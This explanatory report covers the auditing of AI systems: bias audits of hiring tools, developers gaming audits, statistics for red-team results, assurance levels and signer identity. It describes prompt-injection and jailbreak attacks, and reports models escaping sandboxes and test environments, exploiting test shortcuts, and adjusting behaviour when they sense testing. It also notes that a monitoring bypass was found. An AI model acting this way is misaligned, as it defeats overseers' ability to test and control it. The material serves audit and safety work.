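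Combining data from different jobs can hide a disparity within each job. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a warehouse job, and the system selects 30 from group A and 50 from group B. Another 100 from each group apply for an office job, and it selects 50 from A and 30 from B. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.60 for each job, but 1.00 when the jobs are combined. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

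Some applicants won't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues estimate how much this could matter by supposing that all *x* of the missing people belong to one group, and that the system either rejected or selected every one of them:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

If another 100 warehouse applicants had left the question blank, group B's rate could be anywhere from 264/900 to 364/900. With group A's rate held at 40%, the impact ratio would be between 0.73 and 1.01, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor can narrow this range by reporting how many of the 100 were selected. If the system selected 36 and rejected 64, the ratio would be between 0.76 and 0.90.

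### Equal selection rates and equal odds

Demographic parity means that a system selects the same share of every group:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

The impact ratio measures how close a system comes to this, and 1 is exact parity. It takes no account of whether the applicants could do the job. Equalised odds does, by requiring equal selection rates among qualified applicants and, separately, among unqualified ones:

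P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

Suppose 600 of the 1,200 people in group A were qualified, and the system selected 450 of the qualified people (75%) and 30 of the 600 unqualified people (5%). The table shows three possibilities for the 800 people in group B.

| Qualified people selected in B | Unqualified people selected in B | Impact ratio | Equalised odds |
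|---|---|---|---|
| 240 of 320 (75%) | 24 of 480 (5%) | 0.825 | Met |
| 240 of 400 (60%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 0.825 | Not met |
| 240 of 320 (75%) | 80 of 480 (17%) | 1.00 | Not met |

The first two rows have the same impact ratio as the audit, but in the second, a qualified person from group B has a clearly worse chance of being selected than a qualified person from group A. In the third, the system reaches demographic parity by selecting more unqualified people from group B. A system can also meet equalised odds without reaching demographic parity. If only 200 people in group B were qualified, a system that selected 75% of them and 5% of the rest would meet equalised odds with an impact ratio of 0.56.

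When the groups have different shares of qualified people, a system can satisfy both definitions exactly only by selecting qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. That would make it useless for screening.

In hiring, the impact ratio is much easier to check than equalised odds because it requires only each person's group and result. Equalised odds also requires knowing who was qualified, and the employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. The auditor could use recruiters' ratings instead, but if the recruiters underrate group B, a system that copies them can look fair.

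With these choices written down, the claim about the warehouse applicants might look like this:

```json
{
  "systemVersion": "3.1",
  "decision": "Score of 70 or more, so passed to a recruiter",
  "jobType": "Warehouse",
  "dataSource": "Past applications to three employers, rerun",
  "sampleChosenBy": "Auditor, at random",
  "applicationsFrom": "2026-01-01",
  "applicationsTo": "2026-06-30",
  "testedOn": "2026-07-14",
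  "groupSource": "Applicants' own answers",
  "groups": [
    { "name": "A", "applied": 1200, "selected": 480 },
    { "name": "B", "applied": 800, "selected": 264 }
  ],
  "groupUnknown": { "applied": 100, "selected": 36 },
  "metric": "Selection rate of B / selection rate of A",
  "value": 0.825,
  "interval95": [0.73, 0.93],
  "intervalMethod": "Normal approximation on log ratio",
  "threshold": 0.80,
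  "thresholdSource": "US four-fifths rule of thumb",
  "finding": "Above threshold; interval extends below it"
}
```

Anyone can recalculate the ratio, the interval and the effect of the missing data from these counts without seeing the applications, but checking the counts themselves requires access to the underlying records. A real credential would also name the groups and include an entry like this one for every comparison, including the one that gave 0.78.

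### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since enforcement began in July 2023, employers in the city have needed a bias audit from the past year before using software that largely decides which candidates advance.

For software that selects people, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor must also report how many people were left out of the calculations because their group is unknown. For software that scores people, the calculations use the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. For example, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median even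 if one group had nearly all the top scores. The audit would not show this difference to an employer that interviewed only the top 10%.

The data should come from real use of the software. Several employers can pool their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, an auditor can use other data, which the rule calls test data. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, sets no standard for significance, but it does forbid auditors to use software to guess applicants' race or sex. The screening system's auditor reran old applications through version 3.1, so the results would probably count as test data in New York.

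An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the software, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor, and DCWP keeps no list of approved firms.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the date it began using the software, the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It must keep all of this on its website until six months after it last uses the software. The rule doesn't require a version number, a job type or a confidence interval, and it doesn't set a pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

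### What employers posted and the city missed

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. In the final count, 18 employers had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the software, and only 11 had posted both.

The 373 employers with no audit report weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and those that do decide for themselves whether it influences their hiring enough for the law to apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one with nothing to report.

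Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. Employers with bad results may have withheld their reports, since a rejected applicant could use a low ratio in court.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.80. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, which explains some of the apparent gap between this finding and the earlier one. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. When the team assigned all of these applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This is an extreme assumption, and the figure fell to 28% when the team spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

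Some audits had more basic faults. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Some selection rates didn't match the counts in the same table. Some auditors had tested scores from a random-number generator, which tend to look fair however biased the real software is. Employers or auditors also posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, so the earlier results disappeared.

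The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, then examined how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

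According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting, which itself carries out audits under the law. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

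Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner with a bigger budget and more staff, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Audit credentials with a strict schema and simple arithmetic checks would have caught many of the faults in the published audits. Software could have rejected every ratio above 1 and every rate that didn't match its counts. It could also have required the job type, which Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find in 62% of audits, and the date of first use, which they couldn't find in 86%. Gerchick and colleagues recommend machine-readable audits with version numbers for similar reasons. An employer could still have removed an old credential from its website, but anyone with a copy could have proved what the auditor had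 signed.

Credentials would not have helped with the misrouted phone calls or the employers that posted no audit, and they would not have made an auditor independent. A required data-source field would have exposed the random scores only if the auditor had filled it in honestly.

### Passing with selected data or altered answers

Even an honest auditor can sign a misleading result if the developer controls the data. Suppose the screening system really selects 30% of group B, for a ratio of 0.75. A typical sample of 800 group B members would include 240 whom the system selected. If the developer chooses the sample, it can replace 24 of the rejected people with 24 selected ones, and the auditor will calculate a ratio of 0.825.

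*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a company can build a sample that looks representative and passes the fairness test even though the company's full data would fail. Some carefully altered samples escaped detection, especially when the company knew which statistical tests the auditor would run. The best practical defence was a larger sample, because it makes smaller distortions detectable. The paper also recommends that auditors not let the company choose the sample freely and, where possible, keep access to the full dataset or the right to request more samples.

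Access to the full dataset helps only if nothing has been removed from it. A developer could delete the records of some rejected applicants before the auditor arrives, so the auditor should compare the number of applicants in the dataset with the employers' own count of how many people applied.

If the auditor sends test applications to the system over the internet, the developer can alter the answers instead. In the example, it would have to change 24 rejections to selections, or 1.2% of the 2,000 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum number of changes needed to pass a demographic parity test and finds that a few well-chosen changes can be enough.

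The paper's defence is to include some test queries, known as canaries, whose answers the auditor already knows. The auditor can get those answers from crowd workers or by sending the same queries through the developer's public service. If the developer alters *m* of *n* answers and the auditor plants *k* canaries, the chance of catching at least one alteration is:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

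Here *q* is the probability that a given canary is effectively present in the audit. If *q* = 1 and the developer alters 24 of 2,000 answers, the auditor has a 70% chance of detecting the tampering with 100 canaries and about a 95% chance with 250.

The canaries have to look like ordinary applications so that the developer can't recognise them. Systems built on language models can give different answers to the same application, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest developers. The auditor should therefore first send some applications several times and measure how often the answers change.

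Giving auditors deeper access makes some of these tricks harder. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could let auditors run any tests they choose on a system through a controlled connection, without seeing the model's weights. The audits they collected rarely stated what access the auditor had.

The auditor can also cheat by trying several datasets or cut-offs and reporting the most flattering result. Signing and publishing a test plan before the first test would make this harder to hide, because a buyer could compare the plan with the dataset and cut-off in the credential.

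## Writing red-team reports and safety assessments as claims

Red-teamers sometimes find no way to make a system misbehave. This result is harder to report than an impact ratio, because the testers may not have looked very hard.

Suppose two testers try to manipulate version 3.1 of the screening system. They take job applications that scored 60 or less, add text meant to raise the score, and resubmit them. An attempt succeeds if the score reaches 70, the employer's cut-off. None of their 300 attempts succeeds, and the developer wants the credential to call the system "resistant to manipulation".

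### What 300 failed attempts show

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt of this kind succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore report an upper bound of about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a quick way to get nearly the same bound.

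A 1% success rate could still be a problem. If 1,000 applicants a year tried the trick, it would work for about ten of them. Someone who submitted 100 applications under different names would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers had 30 ideas and reworded each one ten times, the ten versions of an idea might all fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 300 attempts amount to only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If the testers split the 300 attempts evenly among three kinds of manipulation, the bound for each kind is 3%.

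None of these figures covers an attacker who adapts. The testers fixed their 300 texts in advance. An attacker who can see the scores could instead keep rewriting a text until it works. Most applicants never see their score, but a company that coaches applicants could buy access to the system, try thousands of variations and sell the best one.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a determined attack in a test of the company's GPT-5.5 model. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They also used a coding agent to build software that kept applying the pattern throughout a conversation. Simpler prompts might not have revealed how serious the weakness was.

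The auditor can test for adaptive attackers by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. If ten testers each spent two days on the system with a full view of the scores, and all ten failed, the upper bound on the chance of success would be 26% for an attacker with similar skill and time. This is a weak guarantee for 20 days' work, but it applies to a more realistic attacker.

### What a red-team credential should state

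Suppose the testers also planted instructions on web pages that applicants link to as portfolios, and some of those attempts worked. The claims might look like this:

```json
{
  "systemVersion": "3.1",
  "safeguards": "Input filter on, as sold to employers",
  "access": "Test account showing scores; no model weights",
  "testedFrom": "2026-07-20",
  "testedTo": "2026-07-31",
  "effort": "Two testers, 20 person-days in total",
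  "method": "All attempts fixed in advance",
  "successCriterion": "Score rises from 60 or less to 70 or more",
  "attackClasses": [
    {
      "name": "Instructions in application text",
      "attempts": 300,
      "successes": 0,
      "upperBound95": 0.01
    },
    {
      "name": "Instructions on linked portfolio pages",
      "attempts": 40,
      "successes": 6,
      "severity": "High",
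      "fixedIn": "3.1.1",
      "retest": {
        "testedOn": "2026-08-20",
        "newAttempts": 100,
        "successes": 0,
        "upperBound95": 0.03
      }
    }
  ],
  "notTested": [
    "Attacks adapted to earlier scores",
    "Instructions inside images",
    "Misuse by the employer's own staff"
  ]
}
```

The credential has to describe the safeguards because one model can be sold as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The card states which of the two was tested in each section. OpenAI (2026) explains in a notice about outside cyber tests that some testers use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capabilities. An attack that works in such a test might fail against the public version.

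*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) points out that API access lets testers send many attempts from a program, while the consumer product is closer to what people will use. The credential should also give the budget, which for an automated attack includes computing as well as working days. In one set of UK AISI cyber tests that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) improved results by up to 59%. The results were still improving at the highest budget, so a reader should treat them as a lower bound on what the model can do.

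The screening system's scores make success easy to judge, but many red-team results are open to argument. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A record of which model produced each answer and a success criterion written before the test would each have settled part of the dispute.

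If software or another model judges success, the auditor should check a sample of its decisions by hand. Suppose the check finds that the judge misses one success in five. With no detected successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is then about 1.2% instead of 1%.

A success rate also needs a unit, such as attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If each attempt independently has a 0.41% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The model is far safer if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of another Anthropic card, avoids this confusion by giving separate results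 for one attempt and for 100.

A fix creates a new version, so the retest in the example applies to version 3.1.1. The testers used 100 new attempts because repeating the old ones would have shown only that the developer had blocked those pages. The 300 failed attempts using application text were made against version 3.1. If the fix changed how the system reads applications, the auditor would have to run those tests again before claiming the 1% bound for 3.1.1.

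The credential names each class of attack but leaves out the wording of the attacks. For each finding, the commercial platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores a severity grade, a score from 0 to 1, the most effective attack prompt, the system's response and a link to the whole conversation. The developer needs all of this to fix the problem, but the auditor can keep it in the encrypted evidence file and put only the severity and counts in the credential.

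### Breaking a safety assessment into claims

The assessor might conclude that the screening system is "safe to use for warehouse hiring". A reader can't check that sentence, and a small change in how the employer works could make it false. The assessor can break it into narrower claims, each with its own evidence, assumptions and validity conditions (the circumstances in which the claim holds).

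| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Valid only while |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in an application rarely gets a weak applicant past the cut-off | 300 failed attempts | Applicants can't adapt their text to the scores | The model, prompt and filter stay the same, and applicants can't see scores |
| Recruiters catch most unqualified applicants who do get past it | Recruiters spotted 46 of 50 planted applications | Recruiters are as careful on a normal day as in the test | Each recruiter's workload stays near the tested level |
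| The employer can stop using the system within a day | A practice shutdown | Staff can screen by hand for a week | The same staff and procedures remain in place |

Splitting up the conclusion exposes its weak steps. Multiplying the 1% bound by the 8% of planted applications that recruiters missed gives an estimate that fewer than one manipulation in 1,000 would get past both the software and the recruiter. The estimate holds only if the two checks fail independently, and an application full of convincing lies might fool both.

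Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out part of its safety assessment in a similar way. It makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, to assess the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Claim 3 is that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Two of the four sub-claims supporting it use only the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining the evidence. The report then lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

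An auditor could sign each claim as a separate credential. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Software could do this when the model version changes, but if recruiters now had twice as many applications to read, someone at the employer would have to report it.

The format also needs verdicts other than pass and fail. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic would have had to overstate what it knew if the credential had only a true-or-false field.

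### The four AI Assurance Levels

UN/CEFACT's template has no field for how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Typical time and access | What the auditor might say | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, safety filters that can be switched off, some private information | "In three weeks of API testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment |
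| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals, test logs and incident records, with staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision | "The company has had no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware |
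| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | "The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything it can't test. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit should catch most deception, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat. The level describes how the audit was done, not its result, so a dangerous system could have a credential for an AAL-3 audit.

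The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, it described only AAL-1 as immediately achievable. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

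The red team in the running example wouldn't reach even AAL-1, because it had two weeks with one version and couldn't switch off the input filter. This may be reasonable for a screening tool, but the credential should record that the assessment fell short of AAL-1 rather than round it up.

Some real audits don't fit neatly on the scale either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 testing some of the software that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. The visit was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the access was much deeper. A credential should therefore state the time and access separately, even if it also gives a level.

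### What developers and evaluators report now

Developers publish a great deal about their safety tests, mostly in long documents called system cards. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card itself and used outside evaluators for some of the rest. The card includes unflattering results, such as one outside partner seeing Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when working as an agent without the usual production safeguards.

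These cards are hard to compare. Digital Applied counted 319 pages in the June 2026 card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later card, Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on what is new because he has already reviewed so many cards.

Cards can also leave out a number that readers need to interpret the results. In one automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model thought it was being tested and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the good results.

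Outside evaluators have shown how much such details can matter. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was that it could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers disqualified runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. OpenAI cites this case and recommends that every report state:

- what claim the test was meant to support
- which system, tools and safeguards the evaluators tested
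- how much time, computing and retrying they allowed
- how they tried to draw out the model's best performance
- how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance

More formal reporting standards cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used these criteria as a checklist to review three developers' reports from spring 2025. An auditor could turn much of a checklist like this into a schema.

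*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, list what they have excluded, record every change to the test, and compare automated grading with human judgement on a sample. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds that evaluators should state which kind of user a test represents. UK AISI considers it an open question what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be.

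*Evaluation Cards* (2026) puts existing results into a common format. It combines information about the model, the benchmark and the test run, then flags scores that aren't comparable and gaps in the documentation. Its monitoring tool covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models, so results can be collected in machine-readable form on a large scale.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) sets out a common way to test AI agents built with different software. The test program sends the agent a task and gets back its answer, along with a list of the tools it used and an explanation that is safe to show an evaluator. A test can fail an agent that gives the right answer but uses a forbidden tool. The result is a report in JSON or as a web page.

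As of August 2026, those reports were unsigned, and anyone who handled one could edit it. Wattamwar and colleagues planned to add hashes of the test plan, agent version and model identifiers, and to sign each report. They had not shown that independent implementations work together, and nobody had deployed the protocol at scale outside their own testing.

The protocol also needs a way to report repeated runs. Wattamwar and colleagues cite an agent that scored 97% when one success in three tries was enough, but about 34% when it had to succeed three times in a row. Both figures fit an agent that succeeds on 70% of individual tries. A credential that records only "passed" could be based on any of these three numbers.

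### What behavioural tests can't show

Red-teaming and most other safety tests are behavioural, meaning that the tester gives the system an input and looks at what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and policies now call for proof of things that such tests can't establish. Their main example is a hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without that objective.

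More tests won't help if the model recognises every one of them. But if it recognised only 90% and misbehaved in the rest, it would have almost no chance of getting through 300 tests undetected. The strength of the argument depends on how reliably models can spot tests and how often a hidden objective would affect their behaviour. If the objective mattered in only one situation in 10,000, a set of 300 random tests would have about a 3% chance of including such a situation.

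Recent models recognise some tests but probably not all. When the evaluator Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model answered every question correctly in the main tests. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, according to OpenAI. The correct answers are still evidence against deliberate underperformance, but weaker evidence than they would be from a model that suspected nothing.

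Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look inside the model as well. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about 10 of every 11 flags would be false alarms. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often don't have.

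They concede that behavioural tests are adequate for claims about bias, specified kinds of robustness and whether a capability is present. Those claims cover most of what the screening system's auditor needs to report. The 1% bound concerns what the system does with certain texts, which the auditor can measure without knowing the system's motives.

For more dangerous systems, the best reply is probably to limit the harm a model could do even if it had a hidden objective, an approach researchers call AI control. An assessor can test whether monitors catch harmful actions and whether the model can get around its restrictions, without proving that its aims are good. Seth and Sankarapu accept that this is useful, but reply that some laws require information about the model itself and that control works only until the protections fail.

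METR's visit to Anthropic shows that the second point is serious. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single software setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring completely. An assessor who relied on control would have to test the monitoring as thoroughly as the model.

The legal part of the argument is less well supported than the technical part. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, policies and other instruments but checked only four against the primary legal text. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the law doesn't directly require outside evaluation. Whatever the law requires, an auditor with only behavioural evidence should write "we found no sign of a hidden objective in these tests" rather than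 "the model has no hidden objective".

### Publishing unfavourable findings

The developer usually pays for the audit and holds the credential, so it can show buyers a good result and keep a bad one to itself. The audit contract determines whether the auditor can publish the result anyway. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of terms, from complete secrecy to a detailed public report. Some contracts could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the work. This might persuade a nervous developer to allow an audit, but a reader who saw only the purpose and dates could easily assume that the system had passed.

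METR's work shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval, although METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. METR and the research group Redwood Research later investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI could redact any private information from that report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The published report explained how significant the redactions were, but the agreement let OpenAI redact much more than security details.

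Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower grounds for redaction. A developer could remove material that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar limits, and say the evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. "Commercially sensitive" still needs a narrow definition, because a bad safety result can reduce a company's sales.

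An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use independent evaluators. Auditors working under either still need clear terms on what they can publish and protection from being sued for publishing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

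Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which the verifier publishes a report whether the developer's evidence holds up, partly holds up or fails. For the screening system, the contract could let the auditor issue a public credential with the version, dates, scope, method and verdict, whatever the verdict is. If the testers find a serious weakness, the auditor could give the developer 60 days to fix it, then publish even if the developer has done nothing. The auditor should also be able to publish if the developer cancels the audit partway through, because otherwise the developer could suppress bad results by cancelling as soon as they started to appear.

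## Establishing who signed and on what authority

The screening system's credential lists its issuer as `did:web:auditor.example`. If a buyer's software downloads the matching public key and the signature passes, the buyer knows that whoever controls that identifier signed the credential. To rely on the 0.78 figure, the buyer must make four more assumptions about the signer.

| Assumption | What supports it | What happens if it is false |
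|---|---|---|
| The key belongs to the auditing firm | A domain name, certificate or official register that ties the key to the firm | A stranger may have written the whole credential |
| The firm is competent to audit hiring software for fairness | Accreditation that covers this kind of work, or qualified staff with a record of doing it | The credential is genuine, but the ratio may be wrong |
| The firm is independent of the developer | Disclosed fees and other ties, contract terms, rules against conflicts of interest | The sample, the cut-off and the wording may all favour the developer |
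| Someone can sanction the firm | A regulator, accreditor or court with power over it | A careless or dishonest auditor loses little and carries on |

Cryptography deals directly only with the key, and someone must still check the identity of the firm that holds it. Competence, independence and sanctions depend on people, contracts and laws. A credential can carry signed evidence about them, but that evidence must come from someone in a position to know.

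### Tying a key to an organisation

The identifier in the example uses the `did:web` method, which relies on an ordinary web domain. The buyer's software turns `did:web:auditor.example` into the address `https://auditor.example/.well-known/did.json`, downloads a small file and finds the public key in it. Setting this up costs almost nothing, but a signature that matches the key only shows that the signer controlled the domain. A fraudster could register `auditor-group.example` in a few minutes and publish a key there.

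If the auditor closes and its domain lapses, the domain's next owner can publish a new key and sign credentials in the old firm's name. The original key also disappears from the site, so the firm's real credentials fail verification. A newer method, `did:webvh`, reduces this problem by keeping a signed history of every change to the file.

Other decentralised identifiers don't rely on domain names. With `did:key`, the identifier is the public key itself, so there is no server to attack, but the auditor can't replace a stolen key without taking a new identifier. Blockchain-based methods can keep a permanent record of key replacements. Neither approach shows which company controls the key.

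X.509 certificates, which secure most websites, link a name to a public key. A certificate authority checks the applicant and signs a certificate containing the applicant's name and public key. Browsers and other software come with a list of authorities to accept. The cheapest certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a domain. Others include the company's registered name, which can still mislead. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, separate from the payments company Stripe, and obtained a genuine certificate in that name.

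A unique number avoids the confusion over names. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that banks already use to identify companies, and the verifiable LEI (vLEI) links that code to a key. GLEIF, the foundation that runs the LEI system, authorises issuers, who check a company and its representatives before issuing its vLEI. The company can then issue credentials to its own staff, so a buyer could confirm that the person who signed the audit was acting for the firm. However, vLEIs use their own credential format and key-management system, which a buyer's W3C software may not support.

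European Union law provides for qualified electronic seals, which are roughly the digital equivalent of a company stamp. An officially approved provider checks the company and issues a certificate. The company then makes each seal with a private key held in a certified device, which makes the key hard to steal but can't stop an employee from sealing a false report. Qualified seals have a special status in European courts. One standard seal format, JAdES, builds on the JOSE envelope, so an auditor already using JOSE would have less to change.

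| Method | What it ties the key to | Who the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| `did:web` | A web domain | The domain registrar, the web host and the authorities that certify websites |
| X.509 certificate | A domain or a registered company name | Every certificate authority on the software's list |
| vLEI | A company's LEI code | GLEIF, the issuer that checked the company and the registers it consulted |
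| EU qualified seal | A legal entity's name and usually its registration number | The approved provider and the national authority that supervises it |

An auditor can combine these methods. *Recognized Entities v1.0*, a draft W3C standard (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026), describes an exporter that signs invoices under its own decentralised identifier. The national business register issues a separate credential confirming that the identifier belongs to a registered company. A foreign customs officer who doesn't know the exporter can check the invoice against that credential. An auditor could do the same if its business register issued a credential for its `did:web` identifier.

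### DigiNotar and the 531 false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates web browsers accepted automatically. An intruder broke into its systems in June 2011 and used them to issue at least 531 false certificates. One of these, issued on 10 July, was valid for any google.com address.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it could find, but missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. In late August a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's own sites, so it rejected the false certificate, which other browsers accepted. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate, almost all of them in Iran. Whoever was intercepting the traffic could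 have read those people's email.

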